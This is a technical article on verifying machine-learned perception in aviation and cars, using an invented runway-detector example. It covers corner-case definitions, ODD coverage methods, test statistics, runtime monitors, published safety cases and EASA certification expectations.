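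The 34 definitions in ISO 21448 include neither "corner case" nor "edge case". The standard's four areas classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Frequency appears separately as the "occurrence" of a triggering condition, which a note describes as the probability of encountering that condition. Putze and colleagues point out that "occurrence" also lacks a formal definition.

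Some definitions make the labels mutually exclusive. Under Koopman and colleagues' definition, a weakness that the team has already designed for cannot be an edge case. But a failure can remain a corner case after the developers have recorded it if the definition is based on wrong outputs.

An image's place in the table can also change. Once the company discovers the problem with pale runways, later failures of that kind belong in the known column instead of the unknown one. Image B can move from unusual to usual if the airline adds airports.

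The company should keep both labels for image B, because the low-sun figure may be a poor estimate for a wet runway. If about 2% of the 400 low-sun approaches had at least 1 mm of water on the runway, the trial included only eight such approaches. The detector could have missed the runway on all eight, which would account for only 8 of the 30 misses. In that case, the declared miss rate of 7.5% would be correct for the low-sun approaches as a group but about 13 times too low for those on a wet runway.

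## Testing corner cases and proving coverage

Combinations of conditions such as a low sun over a wet runway seldom turn up by chance, so engineers have to look for them. Engineers also need to know how much of the operational design domain (ODD) their tests have covered.

### Limits and combinations

The simplest method is to test at the limits of the ODD. A system with eight parameters has 16 limits, a minimum and a maximum for each, and 2⁸ = 256 vertices where every parameter is at a limit. Testing there works well if performance gets steadily worse towards a limit, as it usually does with falling visibility. It won't find a weakness in the middle of the ranges, such as the pale runway in image C.

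To test the middle too, engineers divide each parameter into bins. Eight parameters with five bins each make 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, or cells. Few teams can test that many, so a common compromise is to cover every pair of values. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 700. Each trial has one value for each parameter, so it covers 28 of the 700. Covering them all takes at least 25 trials, and in practice slightly more.

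Pairwise testing assumes that two conditions are enough to cause most failures. A detector that fails only when low sun, haze and a wet runway coincide could pass a pairwise test. There are 7,000 combinations of three values, and covering them all takes at least 125 trials.

### What a run without failures proves

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

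p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large n. For a single trial the exact formula gives 95%, so one success rules out very little. A bound of 0.001 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the engineers want that bound for each of the 700 pairs of values, and every trial covers 28 of them, they need at least

700 × 3,000 / 28 = 75,000 trials

in a perfectly balanced design, where every pair occurs equally often. Those trials would reach at most 19% of the cells. Testing each cell 3,000 times would take about 1.2 billion.

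Even after 75,000 trials, each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the true failure rate were just above 0.001 for all 700 pairs, about 35 would still pass. Keeping the chance of even one such mistake below 5% takes about 9,500 trials per pair and 239,000 in total.

Good detectors can also fail the test. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials, so about 180 of the 700 pairs would not meet the target. After one failure in n trials, the bound is about 4.7/n, so it takes about 4,700 trials to bring it down to 0.001. The runway detector has a much looser limit of 2 misses in 100, so 149 trials without a miss are enough.

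### Waiting for rare combinations

Engineers can use a simulator to create conditions that they would otherwise have to wait for in random recordings. For example, if heavy rain and darkness each occur in 1% of a car's recordings and are independent, they occur together in one in 10,000 recordings, on average.

Rain and darkness may well be related, for example in a region where storms usually come at night. For two conditions with frequencies p and q and correlation ρ,

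P(both) = pq + ρ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

| Correlation | Rain and darkness together | Recordings needed for 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 billion |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 917 | 2.8 million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 300,000 |

A team that multiplies the separate frequencies can badly overestimate or underestimate how often the combination occurs. A seemingly weak correlation of 0.1 makes the combination eleven times as common as the product of those frequencies, while a correlation of −0.01, which would be too small to detect in most datasets, makes it a hundred times rarer.

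### Building scenarios and searching for failures

Bogdoll and colleagues built their driving scenarios from an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a scenario and the relations between them. Their master ontology has 100 classes, including vehicles, pedestrians, actions, weather and the levels of corner case from the earlier driving literature. A designer writes a short script describing, for example, an animal that enters a foggy road when the car comes close. The software turns the script into a separate ontology for that scenario, then into a file that the driving simulator CARLA can run. Camera faults such as dead pixels need additional scripts that run during the simulation.

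The ontology lets a team deliberately produce examples of every level of corner case, and other programs can read and combine the scenarios. But a person still has to think of each scenario, and the ontology doesn't indicate which ones the detector will fail on.

A search program uses the detector's results to choose the next scenario. In one technique, subset simulation, the program might run 1,000 random scenarios and keep the 10% in which the detector came closest to losing the runway. It then generates 1,000 similar scenarios, keeps the worst 10%, and repeats the process. If the scenarios it keeps in the fourth round are exactly the failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, after about 4,000 runs. The same number of random runs would probably have produced no failures. The technique needs a score that worsens gradually as a failure approaches, so it can miss an isolated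 failure among good results.

Many other search methods look only for failures and do not estimate how often they occur. If such a search finds nothing, the 3/n bound does not apply, because its trials are not a random sample. Bogdoll and colleagues also criticise learned scenario generators for concentrating on likely collisions and neglecting other corner cases.

Recorded data can contain conditions that no designer thought of. Besides looking for surprising misses, as in the lidar study at Bosch, engineers can look for images that the network itself processes in an unusual way. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for EASA, describes a measure of this called surprise adequacy. One version divides two distances between patterns of activity inside the network:

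surprise = a / b

Here a is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image of the class that the network predicts, and b is the distance from that training image to the nearest training image of another class. (The consortium's printed formula for a uses the farthest image, presumably by mistake.) With a = 6 and b = 3 the score is 2, and an engineer should look at the image. With a = 1 and b = 4 the score is 0.25. Image C could easily get a low score, because a pale runway that the network classifies as a field may produce much the same activity as a real field.

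### A method that checks every cell

EASA wants test data to cover the whole ODD, but it has not prescribed how developers should demonstrate this. In April 2026, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, proposed a procedure with five steps:

1. Group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that the grouping hides no safety-relevant difference.
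2. Find out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, and separate relations that follow from physics from those that only data can reveal.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Count the cells that contain at least one tested data point. The target is 100%, and the software lists the empty cells so that engineers can create scenarios for them.

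They tried it on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that recommends climbs and descents. It had so few parameters that they skipped the first step.

| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
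| Time to closest approach | 0–60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous recommendation | 9 options | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Two constraints then reduced the 192,000 cells to 76,416, or by 60%. The first removes altitude differences that the aircraft cannot close in the time left. With τ seconds to go, a closing speed of at most 3,200 feet per minute and a near miss defined as 100 feet, the largest relevant difference in feet is

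h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 τ/60)

At 10 seconds this is 633 feet, and from about 26 seconds the whole range counts. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant cells (2.6%). Stefani and colleagues had expected low coverage because nobody had designed the scenarios for this purpose. Each covered cell held about 300 rows on average, and more than two-thirds of the covered cells were ones that the constraints removed as irrelevant. A larger dataset of the same kind might have improved the statistics in the covered cells without filling many of the 74,415 relevant cells that were still empty.

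Stefani and colleagues say that the 60% reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination, but this depends on their assumption that the other aircraft flies level. They note that if it can also climb or descend, the formula needs the sum of both vertical speeds. At 3,200 feet per minute each, the relevant altitude difference at 10 seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. Removing diverging encounters is harder to justify, because a wrong recommendation could turn a diverging aircraft back towards the other one, and tests in those cells would reveal this. The largest reduction, 99.7%, came from the two simplifications in the table, which count a cell as covered even if the tests included only one of the nine previous recommendations.

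### From collision avoidance to images

Some of this applies to a landing camera. The list of empty cells would be just as useful, and some constraints follow from geometry. For example, the time, airport and runway direction determine the sun angle, so many combinations of airport and sun angle never occur.

Weather is harder because the relations between weather parameters come from data. Stefani and colleagues would allow developers to remove very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. But many of those combinations are corner cases by EASA's definition, so the filter could remove the inputs the tests were meant to find. The method also excludes categories without a natural order, such as types of approach lighting.

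The main difference is what a cell contains. In VerticalCAS, the parameters are the network's inputs, so a cell is a small range for each of five numbers. A cell of the runway detector's ODD contains every possible image with, say, a visibility of 10–15 km and a distance of 2–3 km, whatever the colour of the fields. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering the parameters does not guarantee that the features inside a model are covered evenly. Filling an empty cell is also more work for the runway detector, since it takes a realistic image rather than a new set of numbers.

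### What the MLEAP project found

Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the MLEAP project between 2022 and 2024. They used EASA's distinction between a complete dataset, which sufficiently covers the ODD, and a representative one, which has a similar distribution to the real inputs. The consortium counted more than 80 methods for assessing these qualities and selected about 20 for testing (EASA, 2024). The aviation data came from speech recognition for air traffic control, aircraft damage detection, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

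In the speech data, women made 49.5% of the controllers' recordings, although only about 20% of controllers worldwide are women. The MLEAP Consortium therefore rated this part as unrepresentative. But the extra recordings provide better evidence about how well the system understands female controllers. The consortium calls this trade-off necessary because developers must over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them. A search for combinations with few recordings, similar to pairwise testing, identified women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents. This search was possible only because the recordings had labels for gender and accent.

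Whether a dataset has gaps can depend on how its values are grouped. The ACAS Xu data were complete by design, since they contained every entry in the system's lookup tables, about 94 million. When the consortium sorted them by distance to the other aircraft, it found no entries between 1,001 and 2,000 feet and 95% of entries above 2,000. It attributed the gap to its own arbitrary categories. The counts fit a table with 39 distances, none of which lie in the empty category.

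The damage data included only 37 pictures of lightning strikes, three of them in the test set. A model that found the damage in all three could still have a failure rate of up to 63% by the zero-failure formula, while the project's target was 95% accuracy. The consortium added 20 altered copies of each lightning picture. The copies filled many gaps in a plot of the main differences between the pictures, but the activity inside the network followed the same trends as before, and the slides from EASA conclude that the model did not learn from the copies. Activity is indirect evidence of learning, but if the consortium had only counted covered cells, the copies would have looked like progress.

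The consortium found that most methods for detecting corner cases were designed for cameras on cars. It considered statistical methods suitable for exploring corner cases, and formal proofs useful in combination with those methods. It concluded that no single tool was sufficient and that each task needed its own combination of methods and experts. Measuring completeness objectively would require knowing the full range of conditions in service. Stefani and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the written ODD as given.

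### Failures inside a covered cell

Stefani and colleagues concede that a model may still behave incorrectly in a covered cell, because coverage means only that somebody has tested the cell. They compare coverage with an older model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault changes the program's internal state, and the change reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

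Suppose the company divides the runway detector's ODD into 625 cells and tests one random image from each. In 20 of the cells, the detector misses the runway in 20% of images, and in the other cells it never misses. On average, the test will reveal only four of the 20 weak cells. For a 95% chance of revealing any particular weak cell, the company needs 14 images per cell, or 8,750 in total. If all the images show dark asphalt, even 8,750 will not reveal the problem with pale runways.

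A mathematical proof can sometimes cover the inputs between tested points. The MLEAP Consortium wrote in 2024 that most such proofs covered only the neighbourhood of individual inputs, except for some systems with few input dimensions. Collision avoidance can therefore benefit more than image recognition, because it has fewer input dimensions. A proof that the output stays stable under small changes to one landing image gives little assurance about an image from another airport in the same cell.

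The objection is right that full coverage does not show safety, but measuring coverage can still reveal gaps in the test data. A high pass rate on the VerticalCAS data would not have revealed that 97% of the relevant cells were empty.

### The heavy tail

Bogdoll and colleagues call the "long tail of rare events" the core obstacle to the wide use of autonomous vehicles. Each unseen case may add negligible risk, but all of them together could account for most of it. Two hypothetical versions of the runway detector show how this could happen. Both fail in 1 approach out of 10,000, and the company fixes every kind of failure it sees in a million approaches.

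| | Few kinds of failure | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Share of kinds seen in a million approaches | Over 99.9% | About 1% |
| Failure rate after the fixes | Almost zero | Still about 1 in 10,000 |

In both cases the company sees about 100 failures and repairs everything it finds. With the heavy tail, this hardly helps.

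The company can estimate which situation it is in by using the Good–Turing estimate. This puts the chance that the next approach brings a new kind of failure at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of approaches. With the heavy tail, about 99 kinds would have appeared once, so the estimate would be about 1 in 10,000. With only ten kinds, each would have appeared about ten times, so the estimate would be close to zero. The rule works only if the company notices its failures and sorts them into sensible kinds.

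How failures are sorted matters because failures that look different can have a common cause. Pale concrete, frost and dust on a runway might count as three kinds, but better handling of low contrast could fix them all. The tail would then be much lighter than a count of three implies, so the argument that the tail dominates is a reason to measure it, but not proof.

Random trials can also put an upper bound on the total risk without a list of the kinds of corner case. If three million random approaches produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from all kinds, seen and unseen, would be about 1 in a million approaches. The bound holds only for that version of the model and for the mix of airports and weather in the trial, so the company may have to repeat the trial after it retrains the detector.

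## What a safety case does with a known weakness

In the invented trial, the runway detector lost the runway for at least three seconds in 7.5% of approaches into a low sun, and the true rate could be as high as 10.5%. The company can treat this weakness in four ways, each with its own claim in the safety case.

| Treatment | Claim |
|---|---|
| Improve the detector | With the sun within 10 degrees of the camera axis, the new version loses the runway in at most 2% of approaches. |
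| Narrow the ODD | Crews do not use the detector when the sun is within 10 degrees of the camera axis. |
| Detect the condition and hand over | If the detector loses the runway in low sun, a monitor warns the crew early enough for them to continue without it or abort the landing. |
| Accept the residual risk | The remaining misses are rare enough, and their consequences mild enough, to accept. |

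### Improving the detector

The company could train the model on more low-sun images or change the camera. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026) supports changing the camera. It compares ordinary colour cameras with short-wave infrared cameras, which detect light just beyond the visible range. When glare hit the windscreen near the end of a tunnel, vehicle detection dropped sharply with the colour camera but stayed comparatively stable with the infrared camera. In normal light outside the tunnel, the two performed about equally well. But this part of the analysis covers cases in which infrared had the advantage. According to the paper, infrared may not be better in every long-range scene, so it may not be better for a runway 5 km away.

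To support the first claim in the table, the company needs at least 149 new low-sun approaches without a miss. It also has to show that the change did no harm elsewhere. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) provides evidence of this kind for a robot that saw phantom obstacles in glare. Changing the software to suppress unreliable distance measurements raised the success rate at the worst of three glare levels from 28.6% to 91.4%, compared with 68.5% for the best of the simpler filters. At the lowest glare level, every run succeeded before and after the change. The robot still failed in 8.6% of runs in the worst glare, so a safety case would need a second treatment for those.

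An improvement can also make performance worse elsewhere. *From Fog to Failure* (2025) examines one case, in which removing haze from images harms detection in clear ones. A retrained detector may also fail on different images from its predecessor, so the company has to retest any monitor it tuned to the old version.

### Narrowing the ODD

The company could instead exclude sun angles below 10 degrees. Suppose low sun occurs on 2% of approaches in the planned service, a smaller share than in the trial. The camera and model are unchanged, but the expected miss rate inside the ODD falls from 0.35% to 0.2% because low-sun approaches no longer count.

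The company must now show that the flight computer calculates the sun angle correctly and that crews obey the restriction. To show with 95% confidence that crews break the restriction on at most 1% of low-sun approaches, the company needs 299 such approaches without a breach. If 2% of approaches are in low sun, that means recording about 15,000 approaches.

Crews may break the rule when they are short of time, or when a change of wind forces them to land in the other direction at the last minute. At the airport with westward evening landings, the restriction would also often leave crews without the detector just when the sun was in their own eyes.

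### Detecting the condition and handing over

A monitor can calculate the sun angle and warn the crew on every low-sun approach, which enforces the narrower ODD automatically. But the detector works on more than nine out of ten of these approaches. A more selective monitor would examine the image or the model and warn the crew only when the detector was likely to fail.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, explains why the warning matters so much. It uses aviation's scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failures to assess a camera system that alerts pilots to other aircraft.

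| Loss of the whole function | Pilots use it as an aid | Fully autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, no other aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Announced, another aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unannounced, no other aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Unannounced, another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

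The ratings for pilots assume that they keep looking out for traffic as carefully as they would without the system. A company that relies on a handover has to test that assumption, for example with crews in a simulator. It also has to show that the pilots have enough time. At 70 m/s, an aircraft covers 210 m during the three seconds that count as a miss. A warning 600 m from the runway leaves less than nine seconds before the aircraft reaches it.

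Cima and colleagues are sceptical of designs that leave a neural network largely unproven and rely on a monitor and a simple fallback for safety. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but stopping on a runway may be dangerous, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Recognising an unsafe situation may also require a monitor as complex as the network it checks. Even a perfect monitor ensures only that failures are noticed, however frequent they are. A runway detector that handed over control on every evening approach would satisfy a claim that it warns of failures, but it would be of little use.

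### How out-of-domain detectors work and err

Many monitors check whether an input resembles the training data, which they use as a substitute for the ODD. Researchers call them out-of-distribution detectors. An image contains too many numbers for most statistical tests, so the software first reduces it to a few. Cima and colleagues describe two common ways to do this:

- The software calculates properties that people chose, such as brightness and contrast.
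- An autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress images and rebuild them, processes the image. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

If the reduced numbers do not fit the training data, the image does not fit either. But an image can fail to fit even when its reduced numbers do, because the reduction discards information. For example, glare can hide the runway while the image's average brightness stays normal. Cima and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring brightness and contrast in separate parts of the image, and they want developers to quantify how often the detector misses unfamiliar data.

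A detector could recognise every unfamiliar image and still predict mistakes poorly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested this with a network that finds people in photographs. They counted a photograph as unsafe if the network missed anyone in it. They then compared three common out-of-distribution detectors with their own monitor, which they had trained on examples of the network's misses. The monitor compares the network's internal features with those a general-purpose vision model computes from the same photograph, and a large disagreement is a sign that the photograph is unsafe.

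In the table, AUROC measures how well a method ranks unsafe photographs above safe ones, and guessing would again score 50. The last column applies to the photographs that each monitor accepted at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Monitor | AUROC | People found in accepted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3% |
| Three out-of-distribution detectors | 52.5–54.3 | 65.1–65.5% |
| Monitor trained on misses | 92.9 | 84.5% |

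The out-of-distribution detectors were barely better than guessing, because most of the misses occurred in familiar kinds of photographs. Comparing them with the new monitor favours the monitor, since it had learned from labelled misses and they had not. But a simpler monitor with the same labels reached only 69.1%. In rain, snow and fog, the new monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to only 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for unfamiliar kinds of images too, but its results show an average of 34.2% for them.

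*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests landing images under conditions fairly similar to glare. The researchers brightened their runway images in three steps and applied the monitor that checks four image properties.

| Brightening | Images with a detection error | Share of errors the monitor overlooked | Share of all images it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
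| Small | 28.1% | 15% | 81% |
| Medium | 45.1% | 1% | 98% |
| Large | 60.5% | 0% | 100% |

The monitor missed few errors only where it rejected almost every image. The paper concludes that monitors of this kind currently reject too many images to be used in safety-critical systems. The test also brightened the whole image, while the sun would be in only one part of it, so a company would have to repeat the test with real glare.

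### Accepting what remains

Accepting a risk requires an estimate of its size. Suppose the company uses the upper bound of 10.5% for the miss rate in low sun, and assumes that its monitor overlooks 5% of misses. The share of all approaches that have both a low sun and an unannounced miss is then

0.02 × 0.105 × 0.05 = 0.000105

or about 1.05 in 10,000. If the company narrows the ODD and crews keep to the restriction 99% of the time, they use the detector on only 1% of low-sun approaches.

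| Treatment | Calculation | Approaches with an unannounced miss in low sun | Number in 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 × 0.105 | 2.1 in 1,000 | 210 |
| Improved detector, miss rate 2% | 0.02 × 0.02 | 4 in 10,000 | 40 |
| Monitor | 0.02 × 0.105 × 0.05 | 1.05 in 10,000 | 10.5 |
| Narrower ODD | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.105 | 2.1 in 100,000 | 2.1 |
| Narrower ODD and monitor | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.105 × 0.05 | About 1 in a million | 0.1 |

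The safety case also needs evidence of how serious an unannounced miss is, and a named person or body who accepts the result. A miss in clear air, when the crew can see the runway, is much less serious than one that leads them to the wrong runway or a taxiway.

The acceptance can become invalid even if the aircraft does not change. If an airline uses the detector mainly at an airport where 20% of approaches face a low sun, the figure with the monitor rises tenfold, to about 1 in 1,000.

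The sum also leaves out the other 98% of approaches, whose miss rate could be as high as 0.35%. With the same monitor, they would contribute up to 1.7 unannounced misses in 10,000 approaches. Once the company has narrowed the ODD and added the monitor, further work on low sun would hardly reduce the total. Weaknesses such as pale runways would then deserve more attention.

### When the factors depend on one another

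The exact formula for these misses is

P(S) · P(U | S) · P(M | S, U) · P(O | S, U, M)

where S means that the sun is low, U that the crew use the detector, M that it misses the runway, and O that the monitor overlooks the miss. Each probability after the first applies only to approaches on which everything to the right of its bar has happened. The company's calculation replaces them with separately measured averages. It assumes that breaches of the restriction are unrelated to how difficult the approach is, and that the monitor works as well in low sun as elsewhere.

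Glare can make the second assumption false. If the monitor uses images from the same camera, the glare that hides the runway may also blind the monitor. If the monitor fails to catch 40% of low-sun misses instead of 5%, the figure with the monitor alone rises from 1.05 to 8.4 in 10,000.

A wrong clock could defeat both the restriction and a monitor that relies on the sun angle. The flight computer would calculate a harmless angle, the crew would leave the detector on, and the monitor would give no warning. If half of all breaches happened this way, the combined treatment's result would be 1.1 in 100,000, about ten times the figure in the table. The crew are not an independent safeguard either, because they are looking into the same sun as the camera.

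The 5% figure is hard to prove. The trial produced only 30 low-sun misses. Even if the monitor had caught all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share it overlooks would be 9.5%. To bring the bound down to 5%, the monitor would have to catch 59 misses without overlooking any, which would take almost 800 low-sun approaches at a miss rate of 7.5%. A monitor that compares the detector's output with a satellite-navigation position would be less affected by glare, but the company would still have to measure how often the monitor and the detector fail together.

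### Mitigations for each category of data

Kaakai and colleagues assign mitigations to the categories of data in their scheme. The examples in the middle column are from the runway detector.

| Category | Example | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal data on which the model does badly | Sun at 8 degrees | Recognise the input or region and switch to another function; mask or replace the value |
| Edge cases and feasible corner cases | Sun at exactly 0 degrees | Add varied training data; watch for extreme values; switch to a fallback at the limits |
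| Outliers | Visibility of 4 km | Keep the input away from the model; send it to another function; check whether the ODD should change |
| Novelty | Snow on the runway | Search for missing parameters during development; watch for outputs outside the permitted range |
| Inliers | Visibility of 1.2 km recorded as 12 km | Compare with an independent source |

They present their lists as examples and expect edge cases and corner cases to need different measures in some applications. Still, the category can lead engineers to choose the wrong safeguard. Image B, with the sun at 8 degrees and 1 mm of water, is a corner case under EASA's definition. An engineer who looked up "corner case" in this table would install a monitor for extreme values, which would miss image B because none of its values is extreme. If the company excludes sun angles below 10 degrees, image B becomes an outlier, and the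 requirement changes from handling it well to keeping it away from the detector.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. In 2022, a Swedish research project published a complete one for the learned component of SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which ran only in a simulator. The project followed the AMLAS method and released the software, the test data and the 34 documents and other items of evidence that the method requires.

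The ODD is deliberately small: single-lane country roads, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. Low sun is therefore outside the ODD.

When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network reports one, a supervisor examines that part of the image with an autoencoder. If that part looks too unfamiliar, the supervisor blocks the braking and keeps rejecting the object for the rest of the encounter. The supervisor is meant to prevent braking for harmless objects. It cannot detect a pedestrian the network missed, because it runs only after the network has reported one.

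Borg and colleagues tested the component on 208,884 images that they had not used in development.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

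The supervisor solved the problem of false detections, but misses at close range became about 18 times as frequent. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met every requirement, but it met the last one only if the limit is 3%. The written requirement demands success in 99% of sequences, which a failure rate of 2.3% would not meet. One of the two limits is presumably a mistake.

The new misses were also concentrated on one pedestrian, which the averages don't show. Of the 2,762 misses the supervisor added, 2,546 (92%) were images of the only man in the test set, a construction worker. The supervisor probably rejected these images because the training set contained no construction workers. All the added misses occurred within 50 m. If each of the three pedestrians in the test set appeared in a third of the close-range images, as the test design suggests, the component missed the worker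 in about 8% of his close-range images, above the limit of 7%.

Borg and colleagues did check one group separately, children, which they considered the most troublesome. The component missed children in only 0.81% of images within 50 m. Their log of erroneous behaviour lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the supervisor's poor performance at very close range, but not the construction worker. SMIRK braked in all 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, four of them with the worker, and avoided a collision in 23.

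The supervisor would be poor at detecting low sun because it receives only the area around the detected pedestrian. Borg and colleagues limited its input after early experiments in which an autoencoder that received the whole image gave promising results for nightfall and heavy fog but could not pick out small unfamiliar objects. In a real car, another function would have to check that the sun was overhead.

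### What the label changes

If the company declares low sun as a performance limit, the safety case needs a measured miss rate, a mitigation and a notice to the detector's users. The notice might tell crews not to rely on the detector when the sun is within 10 degrees of the camera axis. The law may also require further monitoring or disclosure. A reviewer can check each item and see whether any is missing.

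A company that calls the same weakness a corner case may need only a general claim, such as "unusual combinations of conditions are too rare to affect the overall risk". Nobody then has to measure the miss rate for a particular combination or warn the crew about it.

This makes it easy to use the label to hide a weakness. For example, if 2% of approaches have a low sun and 2% of those also have a wet runway, the combination occurs on only 4 approaches in 10,000. If the detector misses the runway every time and the company provides no monitor, all 4 are unannounced misses. That is almost four times the rate calculated for the whole low-sun weakness with a monitor.

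The company can reply that no document can list every combination of weather, light and airport. A general claim is the only way to cover failures that nobody has yet imagined, and good evidence can support it, such as a large random trial that puts an upper bound on all failures. *CUBICS* notes that complete statistical evidence for an entire system is usually "neither available nor required" in current industrial practice. Safety cases combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

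That reply justifies a general claim about unknown failures, but not the omission of a failure pattern the company has already found. Once engineers know that the detector misses wet runways in low sun, they can record that combination of conditions and estimate how often it occurs, however rare it is.

The company can record every known weakness without running a full trial and writing a separate warning for each. Suppose it has found 200 rare patterns and can show that each causes an unannounced miss on at most 1 approach in 10 million. Together they cause one on at most 2 approaches in 100,000, even if the patterns are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. The company can list the patterns in one table and ask for acceptance of the total. Low sun over a wet runway, at up to 4 in 10,000, would be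 far too frequent for that table and would need separate treatment.

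## What certification rules require in aviation and on the road

A safety case has to satisfy the authority that approves the product. Airliners are approved by aviation authorities such as EASA or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and cars in Europe by national type-approval authorities. Each set of rules must specify who defines the ODD, what the developer must show inside it, what must happen at its boundary, and how the developer records and discloses known weaknesses. Most of the texts that cover these points specifically for machine learning are guidance or drafts.

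### The binding rules for aircraft

EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes and the corresponding FAA regulations apply to a landing camera whether or not its software is learned. The equipment must work as intended in the aircraft's operating and environmental conditions. The flight manual must list the operating limitations, which crews must obey, and any other information they need for safe operation because of the aircraft's design. If the manufacturer later identifies a possible unsafe condition, it must tell the authority within 72 hours under European rules.

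These rules partly determine what the company must disclose about the invented runway detector, whether or not it calls low sun a corner case. If the company excludes sun angles below 10 degrees, the exclusion is an operating limitation and belongs in the flight manual. If it keeps low sun in the ODD and accepts a 7.5% miss rate, crews arguably need to know that too.

The rules do not explain how to show that a learned model works as intended. For ordinary software, engineers trace each part of the code to a requirement, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network.

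### What EASA expects inside the ODD

EASA's 2024 concept paper addresses this gap with a list of numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. The paper is not binding, and EASA describes it as not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can still use it in an individual project through a Certification Review Item, which records how the applicant will deal with a particular certification issue. Meeting the objectives does not guarantee approval. For now, EASA also refuses any system that continues to learn in service.

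The applicant sets the operational design domain (ODD) and traces its parameters to the operational domain (OD) of the larger system. EASA allows the ODD to be narrower than the OD, to cover only conditions where the model meets its requirements. The applicant may use the model's performance to decide when to stop refining the ODD. The runway company could therefore test the detector first and exclude low sun from the ODD afterwards.

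A company could misuse this freedom by removing difficult conditions from the ODD until the model passes. To guard against this, EASA requires experts on the surrounding system to review the ODD's parameters, ranges and dependencies. The company must also report new requirements that arise during development to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. If the company removed low sun, for example, those assessors would have to consider what crews do in low sun without the detector.

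Inside the ODD, the main objectives are these. The examples are invented.

| Objective | What the applicant must show | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | The data meet their quality requirements, including completeness and representativeness | The images cover all visibilities in realistic proportions |
| LM-11 | The training process is stable | Replacing some training images does not produce a very different detector |
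| LM-12 | The trained model is stable throughout the ODD, including edge and corner cases | A little camera noise does not make the runway disappear, even in low sun on a wet runway |
| LM-13 | The trained model is robust in adverse conditions | The detector copes with difficult weather, images from outside the ODD and images designed to mislead it |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | The version installed on the aircraft is also stable and robust | The company repeats the tests after converting the model for the flight computer |

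EASA sets no general pass mark. The applicant defines and documents the acceptable levels, which usually depend on the use.

For LM-13, EASA gives snow and fog as examples of edge or corner cases within the ODD. This is hard to reconcile with its glossary, which defines a corner case as rare on at least two parameters. Fog is a single condition, and at some airports it is common. In the test objectives, "corner case" seems to mean little more than a difficult condition. A company that chose its robustness tests by the glossary definition could leave out frequent fog, which EASA probably wants tested.

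### A guarantee for unseen images

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much the model's error rate in operation can differ from its error rate during development. If G is that difference, the bound has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

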